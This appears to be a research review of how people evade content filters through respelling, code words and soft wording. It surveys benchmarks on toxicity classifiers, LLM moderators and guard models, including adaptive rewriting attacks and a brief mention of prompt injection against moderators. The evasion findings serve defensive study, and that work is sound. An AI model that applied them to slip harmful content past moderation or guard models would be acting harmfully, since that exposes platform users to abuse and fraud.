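Studies with human readers suggest that people are good at reading text whose surface form has been altered. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), 20 participants judged 94% of lightly altered texts to be understandable with their meaning intact. They could see the original beside each altered version, which must have helped. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) gave people the harder task of finding harmful phrases disguised by their visual appearance and typing them out. Recognition was about 74% to 79% even for the hardest disguises. Neither study tested unfamiliar code words, where the Stanford model predicts the largest loss of readers.

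### When readers share a code

If the model is roughly right, better detection of respelling is useful even though evaders respond to it, because it pushes them from disguises that anyone can read towards ones that need explaining. Someone trying to spread a rumour to a million strangers will then fail to get it across to most of them, because they will not know the code.

Changing spellings hinders communication much less in a close group. *#thyghgapp* (2016) examined 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promote eating disorders, after Instagram had restricted some of their tags. Members altered the spellings of those tags in increasingly complex ways. Each new spelling only had to make sense to people who knew the previous one, so the group could move far from the original word without confusing its members at any step.

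Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that posts under the altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community's posts did. This doesn't prove that the restrictions made anyone worse, since the most committed members may have been the most likely to follow the new tags. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to organisations that offer help. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes similar communities using images and sounds as signals that members recognise but outsiders miss, and a text filter can't detect these.

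The need to be understood limits evasion even less in private conversation. A groomer needs only one reader, and if the child doesn't understand a disguised request, the groomer can explain it in the next message. In the Stanford model, evaders want the largest possible audience, so the model fits public posts much better than the most dangerous conversations in the Roblox audit.

Penalties may restrain some users who are not held back by the need for readers. Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* describes a study by Roblox and a Northeastern researcher, which found that longer suspensions made users with reported bad behaviour less likely to repeat it, with little effect on how much they played. But a platform can only suspend people it catches or hears about, so a user who has learned to hide an offence from both the filter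 and other players would look reformed.

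## How much do toxicity classifiers lose when the text is disguised?

A toxicity classifier usually catches more abuse than a word list when people write normally. *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) tested a word list and four classifiers on 240 offensive tweets. The list caught 54%, Perspective 68% and the other three classifiers between 61% and 69%. These figures measure only recall, so they don't show how many harmless tweets each system flagged.

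A classifier has this advantage because it adds up weak evidence. The message telling a newcomer to leave combines everyday words in a way that is more common in abusive comments than in harmless ones, so the classifier can flag it.

Perspective's lead over the list shrank from 14 points to about 5 when the team replaced the most telling words with others that people use in similar ways. Perspective then caught about 40% of the tweets and the list about 35%. The classifier that had done best on ordinary tweets fell from 69% to about 32%, no better than the list. The true losses are probably smaller, because some replacements changed the meaning. Readers who checked 50 rewritten tweets from a second collection found that 62% kept their full meaning and 34% kept part of it.

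Part of this weakness comes from the training labels. If a few hundred words can separate most abusive comments from harmless ones, training does little to make the model learn anything else. Disguised words are also rare in the training data. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) point out in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* that the standard collections come from places without a toxicity filter, where users had no reason to disguise insults.

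### What the tokeniser does to a respelled word

Many classifiers are adapted versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and BERT has an embedding for each piece. Common words have their own entry in the vocabulary. For any other word, the tokeniser takes the longest entry that matches the beginning, then does the same with the rest.

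Suppose a small vocabulary contains "kitten", "kit", "ten", "tt", "en" and every single letter, digit and punctuation mark.

| Spelling | Pieces | Where else these pieces occur |
|---|---|---|
| kitten | kitten | Only in text about kittens |
| k1tten | k, 1, tt, en | In thousands of unrelated words and numbers |
| kiten | kit, en | In text about equipment, and at the end of many words |
| kit.ten | kit, ., ten | In text about equipment and numbers |

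Real vocabularies are much larger and split words differently, but the effect is the same. Everything the model has learned about "kitten" is attached to a piece that no longer appears in the input. The model can still work out the word from the surrounding text, or from the sequence of pieces if that spelling was common in its training data.

Small differences in how a system prepares its text can therefore decide whether a disguise works. The usual version of BERT removes accents before splitting the text, while the related model RoBERTa keeps them. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that a program that adds accents to letters fooled BERT in at most 13% of cases and RoBERTa in at least 99%. When they removed the accents for RoBERTa too, the program fooled it in at most 17% of cases.

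### Tests from 2017 to 2023

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested Perspective on 24 February 2017, soon after its launch. Nine insulting phrases from Perspective's own website scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity. With small changes to the spelling or spacing of the insults, the same phrases scored between 2% and 20%. Negated versions of the originals, such as "It's not stupid and wrong" for "It's stupid and wrong", still scored between 65% and 84%, so the scores depended much more on how the insult was spelled than on what the sentence meant.

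Nine phrases are enough to prove that evasion was possible but not how often it would work, especially since the team kept trying changes until one succeeded. The team also noticed that Perspective handled random misspellings fairly well.

Kurita and colleagues respelled the words most associated with abuse in a large set of Wikipedia comments and added harmless words at the end. A BERT classifier's recall fell from 91% to 60%, and the recall of a simpler model that only weighs individual words fell from 82% to 34%. Respelling caused most of BERT's drop, since it still caught 88% when the team only added harmless words. Ten readers rated a sample of the comments and found the disguised versions about as toxic as the originals.

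BERT's AUC fell much less, from 0.97 to 0.90. Many disguised comments still scored above harmless ones but no longer reached the threshold. A service could catch some of them by lowering the threshold.

Both studies used disguises devised by researchers. Le and colleagues instead collected over 600,000 respellings from 18 million sentences that people had posted or typed into search engines. Their method, ANTHRO, looks for words that sound alike and differ by only a few characters. They then tried these respellings on 200 toxic comments. In a static test, Perspective caught 95% of the originals, 90% when the team respelled a quarter of the words at random and 82% when they respelled half. (The paper calls these figures precision, but every comment was toxic, so they must be recall.) In an adaptive test, where the team chose each respelling for its effect on a classifier's score and also allowed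 machine-made ones, Perspective caught only 12%.

*NoisyHate* (2023) is a test set of toxic comments with human-written respellings. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's accuracy was 0.814 on clean versions of the comments and 0.672 on the respelled ones. BERT reached 0.557 on the respelled comments. Because every comment in the set is toxic, accuracy equals recall, and Perspective's miss rate rose from about 19% to 33%. For the same reason, the set can't measure how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless comments.

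The figures in this history are for systems as they were between 2017 and 2023, and Perspective changed during that time. Rusert and colleagues describe its model as built on word embeddings, while a 2022 paper by Perspective's developers presented a new generation of models that take single characters as input. Differences between the studies may come from changes in the model as much as from the disguises.

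### Machine-made and human-made disguises

Le and colleagues also checked how many machine-made disguises real people use. They took five common swear words, generated respellings with several programs, and counted those that at least 50 different Reddit users had written. The best of the older programs, which imitates typing errors, produced 244 respellings, of which 52% met that standard. A program that swaps in look-alike characters produced 31, none of which did. ANTHRO's share was 82%, but a high share is expected because it only proposes spellings that somebody has already used.

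In a second check, on news comments and a list of over 3,000 offensive words, the shares were 7% for the typing-error program and 56% for ANTHRO. Human readers also thought ANTHRO's versions kept the original meaning better. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025), the published version of the test set, likewise reports that human-written respellings differ from those in machine-made collections.

People are good at choosing which words to disguise. Earlier studies often altered every word, which probably exaggerates the damage, or one random word, which probably understates it. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch asked people to pick the words they would disguise in a post. Disguising those words did almost as much damage as an attack that could use the model's inner workings.

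Human-written respellings are therefore the better guide to what a forum will receive from ordinary evaders, but ANTHRO's search by sound can't find new code words and will miss many abbreviations. Any collection also becomes outdated as people invent new spellings. Machine-made disguises are more useful for estimating what someone could achieve with a program and many attempts.

### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

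The broadest recent comparison, *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), tested existing classifiers on nine machine-made disguises in English. The table gives accuracy on five of these disguises for Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and the multilingual version of Detoxify, an open classifier. Half the texts in the source collection were toxic, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Disguise | Harmless example | Perspective | OpenAI | Detoxify |
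|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | ki#tt!en | 77% | 66% | 60% |
| Repeated letters | kiiitten | 65% | 52% | 59% |
| Look-alike characters | k1tt3n | 65% | 51% | 83% |
| Abbreviation or slang | KTN | 51% | 51% | 53% |
| Unrelated words in front | apple earth kitten | 64% | 81% | 82% |

Perspective averaged 65% accuracy across all nine disguises, compared with about 87% on ordinary text. No classifier was best at everything, and all three did little better than guessing on abbreviations. The test was harsh because it included only disguised texts that had already got past other detectors. The harmless texts were disguised as well, so the accuracy figures reflect both toxic texts missed and harmless texts wrongly flagged.

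Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, report that replacing a few words reduced the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers to almost zero, but this result is less serious than it sounds. The attack needs access to the model's weights, which people who post on a platform rarely have. The near-zero figures also seem to cover only the texts on which the attack worked, which were 33% to 69% of the total, depending on the model and the data. In the tests on Wikipedia comments, only 583 of the 7,400 texts were toxic, but the attack changed RoBERTa's classification of 2,415 texts and BERT's classification of 5,026, so most of these must have been harmless comments that the attack made look toxic, which isn't evasion.

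Perspective is still running in December 2026, its last month, but Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool has fallen. It won't help users move to a replacement. From January, researchers won't be able to repeat any of the Perspective tests, and services that relied on Perspective will need to measure their new filters from scratch.

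### Defences against unfamiliar disguises

The easiest defence is to normalise the text before the tokeniser splits it. In tests by Rusert and colleagues, look-alike characters lowered the classifiers' recall by an average of 37 points, but by only 7 once the team had converted them to ordinary letters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a similar result for detecting machine-written text, where look-alikes succeeded against a RoBERTa detector in 41% of cases, and in 2% after conversion to Latin letters.

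A spelling corrector guesses which word the writer meant. Le and colleagues added one to classifiers that already converted accents and look-alike characters. The success rate fell from 81% to 66% for disguises that imitate typing errors, and from 81% to 74% for human-written respellings. Correctors learn from common or randomly generated mistakes, and deliberate respellings don't follow the same patterns.

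A third approach is to avoid word pieces. In a character-level model, "kitten" and "k1tten" have five of their six characters in common. But one model that Kurita and colleagues tested already built its words from characters, and it still lost 36% of its recall. They therefore trained a character-level model to recover disguised words from their letters and context. It caught 64% of respelled toxic comments, compared with 61% for BERT. Averaging the two models' scores helped more. This caught 73% of toxic comments with both respellings and added words, while each model alone caught about 60%.

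Le and colleagues built a classifier that uses the sound of words instead of their spelling. ANTHRO's respellings fooled it in only 2% to 15% of cases, which isn't surprising, because ANTHRO selects words by the same sound code. When the attack could also use machine-generated typos, it succeeded in 86% of cases on one task and 92% on another.

Adversarial training adds disguised examples, with the correct labels, to the training data. It works well on the disguises in those examples. In the study by Kurita and colleagues, it raised BERT's recall on disguised comments from 60% to 77%. It helps much less with other disguises. Kang and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on one disguise at a time and tested it on the rest, and on many of them it did no better than chance. (*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) also compares training on ordinary and disguised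 texts, in Korean.)

Training carries over better when the examples are more varied. Le and colleagues trained BERT on respellings from a separate set of news comments, which cut ANTHRO's success rate from 71–82% to 30–41%. Kang and colleagues trained their system, ContiGuard, on all nine disguises one after another, with safeguards against forgetting the earlier ones. It averaged 86% on them and beat the previous best score on NoisyHate, which was not part of its training. It did even better on NoisyHate when trained on only 20% to 60% of the data, probably because people's own respellings are milder than machine-made ones. Since NoisyHate contains only toxic comments, some of the improvement could come from flagging more text of every kind.

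Adversarial training makes classifiers perform worse on ordinary text. In the study by Kurita and colleagues, BERT's F1 on undisguised comments fell from 0.69 to 0.65. Performance can drop much more on harmless text with unusual spelling. *TaeBench* (2024) trained two classifiers on machine-made disguises that had passed a quality check, which lowered their miss rates on similar texts to 13% and 23%. The team then added harmless altered texts to the training data to reduce false alarms. One classifier flagged only 4% of such texts in the test, but the other, a small relative of BERT, still flagged 53%.

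## Does a language model that reads for meaning resist evasion better?

BERT, the basis of many toxicity classifiers, was trained on English books and Wikipedia, which rarely contain spellings like "k1tten". Large language models are trained on much more of the web, including forums where people disguise words, explain slang and complain about filters. Their tokenisers still break a respelled word into fragments, but the models' training data contains many such fragments, and the models can use the rest of the sentence to work out what they mean.

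Context can help a language model detect evasion even when nothing is misspelled. Suppose a forum bans the sale of kittens and a member offers "two umbrellas, eight weeks old, litter-trained". A blocklist finds no forbidden word, and normalisation has no altered spelling to undo. A language model can infer from "eight weeks old" and "litter-trained" that the umbrellas are kittens. If the member writes only "two umbrellas for sale, message me", the message gives no clue to the model or to a human moderator who doesn't know the code.

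### Applying a written rule

Language models can also follow a policy written in ordinary language. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they had labelled by hand. The policies they gave each model ranged from short definitions of the forbidden categories to detailed rules with exceptions, with a maximum length of 3,014 words.

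In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the human labellers judged 27 unsafe. Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67% of those, and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own system flagged no safe posts but found only 12% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.22. Both F1 scores are rough because the sample had so few unsafe posts. Another 1,000 posts resembled ones that Bluesky had moderated, but Bluesky had not moderated them. About 350 of these were unsafe. Four leading models found 84% to 88% of them, and 72% to 80% of the posts each model flagged were unsafe.

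With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, was much harder to adapt to the rules. Its F1 on the random sample was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from, and it still scored lower when given the full policy. Training a model to recognise one fixed set of harms may make it worse at applying someone else's rules.

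Small changes in a policy's wording can also change the verdict on the same message, according to *Case as Judge* (2026). In the Bluesky test, the models kept 95% to 96% of their verdicts when the team added or removed detail. But if fewer than three posts in a hundred are unsafe, changing four or five verdicts per hundred can double the number of flags. *Case as Judge* proposes comparing each message with stored examples instead, so that moderators can change the policy by relabelling the examples. Majumdar's team found that showing Gemini 3.5 past decisions worked about as well as written rules, but for the leading models it took about three times as long and cost about three times as much.

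Because a language model takes instructions in ordinary language, a sender can write instructions to it in the message under review. This is called prompt injection, and blocklists aren't vulnerable to it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) gives this as one reason why a policy in a prompt is not stable enough on its own.

### Using a word and mentioning it

Someone who writes "He called me an idiot, so I left" is reporting an insult, not making one. A blocklist that includes "idiot" flags the sentence anyway. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to tell a reported insult from a direct one, but it doesn't always do so.

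*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models on the same texts under separate rules. One rule covered harsh language but exempted mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe or dominated the text. Another covered the author's harmful intent. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts that broke the language rule but only 33% of those that broke the intent rule. The models also tended to flag mild, joking and quoted language despite the exemption.

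The results varied widely with the data. On a test set from OpenAI, GPT-5.2 caught 90% of the texts that broke the intent rule. The correct answers came from another model's scores, and people checked a sample of them, so some apparent errors may be disagreements between two models. Still, the models often gave the same verdict under rules that called for different ones. A service that writes a careful exception for quoted insults should test whether its model applies it.

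### Coded words on TikTok and Bluesky

A language model should help most with code words, because normalisation can't undo them. For *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts in English, all from October 2025 or later. Two annotators marked every expression with a disguised or indirect meaning and found at least one in 44.8% of the captions and posts. The share would be lower in ordinary posts, because the team searched for likely code words.

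Three language models then looked for the same expressions and, given only four examples, classified 79% to 82% of the posts correctly. The better of two simple trained classifiers, both much weaker than BERT, scored 68%, and calling every post uncoded would have scored 55%. The team tested the classifiers only on posts whose search terms had not appeared in the training data, which reasonably imitates a group picking a new code word.

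The team mainly wanted to know whether describing the possible disguises in the prompt helps. They wrote a taxonomy of 11 ways to hide a meaning, with 33 subtypes. These include respelling, abbreviation, emoji, and giving an everyday word a new meaning, as with "umbrella" for "kitten". The table shows the share of posts each model classified correctly with and without the taxonomy.

| Model | English, without | English, with | Chinese, without | Chinese, with |
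|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% |

The taxonomy helped every model, though Sonnet 4.6 gained only one point in English. Four older taxonomies gave mixed results, and two of them made GPT-5.4 slightly less accurate than with no taxonomy. Perhaps an incomplete list of disguises makes a model more likely to miss those that aren't on it. About 15% of the coded expressions combined several disguises, which is another reason to prefer a taxonomy with broad coverage.

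In English, all three models found more of the marked expressions with the taxonomy, but two became less precise. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the expressions, up from 48%, while its precision fell from 79% to 71%. Sonnet 4.6 lost about three points of precision, and DeepSeek V4 gained three.

The Chinese texts were 800 Google Maps reviews from another team's collection, about half of them coded. Without the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 did little better than guessing. Language may not be the only cause, because reviews are a different kind of text from captions, but a model that reads coded English well can still do poorly on coded Chinese.

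All these figures measure detection of coded language, which is often harmless. Flagging a TikTok creator who writes "lebean" to avoid an unfair penalty would count as a correct detection. The team therefore suggests using such a detector to choose posts for further review and warns against removing posts based on its output alone. The test was also static, so it didn't measure how well the detector works once people change their wording to avoid it.

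### Twelve rounds of rewriting

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most demanding test of how well language models moderate posts written to evade detection. The team started with 5,002 real Chinese posts that had escaped moderation until users reported them. The posts included abuse, pornography, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that steers people to contacts outside the platform. The team grouped them by aim and disguise into 229 clusters.

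The study tested 13 moderators: seven leading language models, three small ones, and a fine-tuned version of each small one. In the static test, which used the posts as written, the seven leading models missed an average of 38.4%. In the adaptive test, another language model repeatedly rewrote the posts in response to the moderator's decisions. A rewrite counted as a miss only if it got through with its harmful meaning still recognisable. After twelve rounds, the average miss rate had risen to 80.3%.

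| Moderator | Missed as written | Missed after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |

Most of the rise came in the early rounds. Abuse was the hardest to hide, with 62.5% getting through, compared with 91.7% for pornography and 89.8% for gambling and fraud. An insult has to stay recognisable as an insult, which may limit how far anyone can reword it. In one cluster of posts that steered people to social media accounts, the moderators caught every original but missed 94% of the rewrites. A good score on fixed examples is therefore weak evidence that a model will catch posts from someone who keeps rewording them.

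Many of the rewrites also evaded models that had not been used to produce them. Jian's team took 1,000 final rewrites made to evade one leading model and tested them on another, which missed 49% to 55% of them. Keeping its choice of moderation model secret would therefore only partly protect a platform.

### How far to trust the 80%

The posts were collected because they had already evaded a filter, so the 38.4% miss rate doesn't estimate how much ordinary abuse these models would miss. It could even be a good result, since the models caught about 62% of posts that had got past the platforms' existing moderation. But EvoHarmBench contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure how often the models flag them by mistake, and a moderator that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

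The moderators' instructions also discouraged over-blocking. For most kinds of harm, the model had to pass a post if the evidence was insufficient. Stricter instructions would probably have caught more of the posts, but they would also have flagged more harmless ones on a real platform. The instructions can't fully explain the 42-point rise, though, because they were the same in both tests.

A language model judged whether each rewrite was still understandable by comparing it with the original. Readers on a platform don't see the original, so some of the "readable" rewrites might puzzle the strangers whom an advertiser or a scammer needs to reach. Human reviewers who checked a sample recognised the harmful meaning in 84% of the rewrites the model had accepted and 77% of those it had rejected. By that standard the score is too low, because the model rejected many rewrites that people understood.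 But the reviewers were also judging whether the original meaning had survived, which is different from reading the post without the original.

The choice of rewriting model mattered most. The team repeated the test against Gemini 3.1 Pro with three rewriters. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the rewriter used for the main results, 73.0% of the posts got through. With Qwen3-32B, 39.9% got through, barely more than the 37.1% that Gemini had missed without any rewriting. With GPT-5.5, 12.3% got through, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or wrote something harmless in 79.5% of cases. About 60% of the rewrites it did attempt succeeded.

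The 12.3% therefore mostly reflects GPT-5.5's refusals and is not good evidence that Gemini moderates well. The Qwen result is more informative because it suggests that a less skilled rewriter may gain very little from twelve rounds. Human evaders probably vary in skill at least as much as the rewriting models do, and few would revise the same message twelve times. A capable model that didn't refuse the task achieved the 80.3% against these moderators, and ordinary users would probably do worse.

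Training on more moderation data did not substantially reduce the miss rate. The team fine-tuned the three small models on 5,000 posts from a real platform, half of them harmful. The miss rate after twelve rounds fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two. These posts came from ordinary moderation work, so training on rewritten posts might still help, as it did for the classifiers in earlier studies.

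Evasion clearly still works on newer, stronger models. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-6 Astra in an October test of filters for AI requests, and an adaptive search got 11 of 50 harmful requests past that model. The tasks and attacks differ too much from EvoHarmBench's to compare the results. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on altered Chinese characters. It separates failures to read a character, to recover the intended word and to judge the message, whereas EvoHarmBench's miss rate combines them.

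### Do guard models still react to words?

A model may understand a sentence and still give too much weight to its most alarming words. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in about 300,000 English sentences from web pages. They compared three guard models with four filters that developers use to clean training data. The filters were a blocklist of slurs, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary and two toxicity classifiers.

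The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa with the sexual-vocabulary list was 0.25 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. All three guard models agreed only weakly with the slur list and the classifiers.

This correlation could arise without word matching, because sentences with sexual vocabulary are often about sex, and these guard models are meant to flag some sexual content. The guard models also flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Most of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences were for privacy or intellectual property, which neither blocklist covers. So the guard models do more than match words, but we can't tell from the audit how much the words themselves contribute.

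The pattern affects the people the sentences mention. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 44% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The sexual-vocabulary list had a similar gap, flagging 77% and 49%. Some of these differences may reflect the kinds of web pages that mention each group. For example, the guard models flagged 66% to 99% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, but the list also flagged 99% of them, so many of these sentences may come from sexual advertising.

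Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. This figure can't be read as a guard model's error rate on a forum, because the sample contained extra cases on which the systems disagreed, and the students had to weigh the harm of keeping each text against the harm of removing it. Some of the sentences they would have kept were advertisements or political claims that a forum might reasonably forbid.

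Holding the meaning fixed is a better way to isolate the effect of wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) does this with 647 harmful requests to an AI system, each in three versions from soft to blunt. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the soft versions, 77% of the middle ones and 94% of the blunt ones. It still tended to score the soft versions above harmless requests, with an AUC of 0.70, and other guard models reached up to 0.96. A lower threshold would therefore catch some of the missed requests but also flag more harmless ones.

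Soft wording is a serious problem because the text stays just as easy to read. It contains no misspellings for a spelling corrector to fix and no code for the reader to learn. A guard model that depends on blunt words will miss a polite harmful request even if it can recognise every respelling.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Many guard models process a text in order, and their confidence often jumps from low to near certainty when a short, unsafe-looking fragment appears. Several also did worse when the decisive words came early in a long text and harmless filler followed. A guard model that instead scores how well the whole text fits each verdict changed its confidence more gradually.

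Some weaknesses may have specific causes inside a model. Furniturewala and Zubiaga extended their work on altered texts to Llama Guard 2 and examined its attention heads, small components that determine how words in a text affect one another. Switching off a single head restored up to 37 points of accuracy on altered texts and lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points. Nobody yet knows whether attackers could exploit another head instead.

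Training can also make a model rely less on alarming words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small model trained to explain its verdicts. It had an F1 of 92.9 out of 100 on a test built around harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Llama Guard 2 and 3, which are far larger, scored lower, so a model's reliance on such words seems to depend at least as much on its training as on its size.

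### The same disguises against different filters

A fair comparison would test each kind of filter on the same harmful texts, with disguises adapted to that filter. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* comes closest. It tests 13 systems, including Perspective, several guard models and general language models, but no blocklist. The table shows how many harmful texts got past five of these systems after three standard programs had altered the texts.

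| System | Type | Missed after standard alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Toxicity classifier | 32–33% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 62–63% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 22–23% |
| GPT-4o | General language model | 8–10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | General language model | 5–8% |

The general language models did best, but ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard model from Google, did much worse than Perspective. A guard model therefore does not necessarily resist disguise better than an older classifier.

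GPT-4o's advantage over Perspective came mostly from being better at recognising harm, even in unaltered texts. Perspective missed between 6% and 38% of those texts, depending on the kind of harm, while GPT-4o missed between 0% and 11%. The standard alterations seem to have raised both systems' miss rates by only a few percentage points.

The advantage disappeared when the team used its own attack, which relies on how the text looks to a person. With one attempt, Perspective caught 1% to 6% of the texts in each category of harm and GPT-4o caught 2% to 4%. With up to three attempts, nearly everything got past every system. Both kinds of filter mainly process a sequence of characters, so a better understanding of language doesn't help much when the message depends on how the text looks.

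The claim that language models resist persistent evaders better is an inference, because no published study seems to have compared a blocklist, a classifier and a language model in the same adaptive test. Sabadin and colleagues ran all three kinds of filter on the same cases, but their test was static and concerned meaning rather than disguised text. EvoHarmBench is adaptive but includes only language models.

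A language model that reads for meaning probably resists evasion better than a blocklist, since a writer who is free to rephrase can nearly always avoid the listed words. The case that it resists evasion better than a classifier is much weaker. When Le and colleagues adapted respellings to a classifier's scores, Perspective missed 88% of toxic English comments. The leading language models in EvoHarmBench missed 62.5% of abusive Chinese posts, but the languages, texts and attacks all differed, so the 25-point gap can't be attributed to the models. A useful experiment would run EvoHarmBench's rewriting against a well-trained classifier and add harmless posts, to compare the classifier with the language models at the same false positive rate.

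Better filter models may not stop all evasion if they must use much less compute than the AI system they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some language models have harmful prompts that no much faster filter can tell from harmless ones. The result rules out a guarantee that such filters work for every model, but it doesn't predict how often real filters fail, because the models in the proof are contrived.

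## What changes in agglutinative languages such as Turkish and Korean?

English words have few forms, so a forum that blocks "kitten" can add "kittens" to its list and catch most mentions of the animal. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish, Finnish and Korean build words by adding suffixes to a stem, usually one suffix for each piece of grammatical information. "From our books" is a single Turkish word, "kitaplarımızdan", which consists of "kitap" (book), "lar" (plural), "ımız" (our) and "dan" (from).

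A Turkish noun is singular or plural, has one of six possessive endings or none, and stands in one of six cases, which gives 2 × 7 × 6 = 84 combinations. Some combinations share a spelling, such as "kitabın", which means both "of the book" and "your book", so "kitap" ("book") has 58 different spellings before any further suffixes are added. Oflazer, in *Spelling Correction in Agglutinative Languages*, puts the basic forms of a Turkish noun at about 170, not counting new words formed with other suffixes. A Finnish noun has about 2,000 forms and a Finnish verb about 12,000.

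### How ordinary grammar gets past a list

Suppose a Turkish forum blocks "kitap".

| List entry | Spellings of "kitap" caught | Other words caught |
|---|---|---|
| The whole word "kitap" | 1 of 58 | None |
| Words that start with "kitap" | 32 of 58 | "kitapçı" (bookseller) |
| Words that start with "kitap" or "kitab" | 58 of 58 | "kitapçı" and "kitabe" (inscription) |

A filter that looks for words starting with "kitap" (Turkish for "book") misses 26 spellings because the "p" becomes "b" before a suffix that begins with a vowel, as in "kitabı" (the book, as the object of a verb) and "kitabım" (my book). These are standard spellings that people use without trying to evade anything.

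A final "k" also often changes, becoming "ğ". Biyik, Lee and Feldman (2024) had to allow for this in *Turkish Delights* when they searched Turkish text for euphemisms. Their pattern for a phrase about ending a pregnancy starts with "hamileli", stopping just before the final "k" of "hamilelik" (pregnancy), so it also finds "hamileliğini" (her pregnancy). They gathered about 6,000 passages with patterns like this, and volunteers then separated the euphemisms from the literal uses. For example, "mercimeği fırına vermek" means to put the lentils in the oven, but it can also mean to have sex. Even a stem pattern that finds every form of the phrase can't distinguish between the two meanings.

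### Dotted and dotless i

Capital letters cause another problem. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Algorithms in Cyberbullying Detection* (2021) lists I and İ as separate letters in the 29-letter Turkish alphabet. The lowercase form of I is ı, without a dot, and the lowercase form of İ is i.

Filters usually convert text to lowercase so that capitals don't affect matching. If a filter uses Unicode's default rules without correcting for Turkish, a writer can evade it by typing some Turkish words in capitals. The rules turn I into i, which is right for English but wrong for Turkish, so "KAPI" (door) becomes "kapi" and doesn't match a list entry for "kapı". They also turn İ into an i followed by a separate dot character, so "KİTAP" (book) doesn't match "kitap" unless the filter removes the extra dot.

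Turkish case-conversion rules fix both words but turn the English "KITTEN" into "kıtten". A service with users in both languages can choose the rules for each message, which is difficult when people mix languages. It can instead treat ı and i as one letter, but then "sınır" (border) matches an entry for "sinir" (nerve).

Many people drop Turkish's special letters without meaning to hide anything. In Oflazer's sample of misspelled Turkish, 34% of letter-substitution errors involved a few pairs such as ş and s, ı and i, or ü and u. Oflazer attributes nearly all of these pairs to keyboards that lack Turkish letters or make them awkward to type. A filter that treated every such spelling as suspicious would flag many ordinary users.

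### Analysers need valid words

A stemmer cuts endings off by rule, so the list needs only stems. Simple stemmers have no dictionary and sometimes cut too much or too little. A morphological analyser combines a dictionary of roots with rules for the order of suffixes and for sound changes such as "p" to "b". It breaks "kitabı" into "kitap" plus an ending, and it treats "kitabe" (inscription) as a separate word because it has its own dictionary entry. The forum can then list "kitap" once and catch all 58 spellings without flagging "kitabe".

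Deliberate misspelling defeats morphological analysis. If someone types "k1tabı", no combination of root and suffixes fits, so the analyser returns nothing. Counting the edits between the disguised word and the listed one doesn't help much, because suffixes count as edits too. Even undisguised, "kitaplarımızdan" is ten edits from "kitap".

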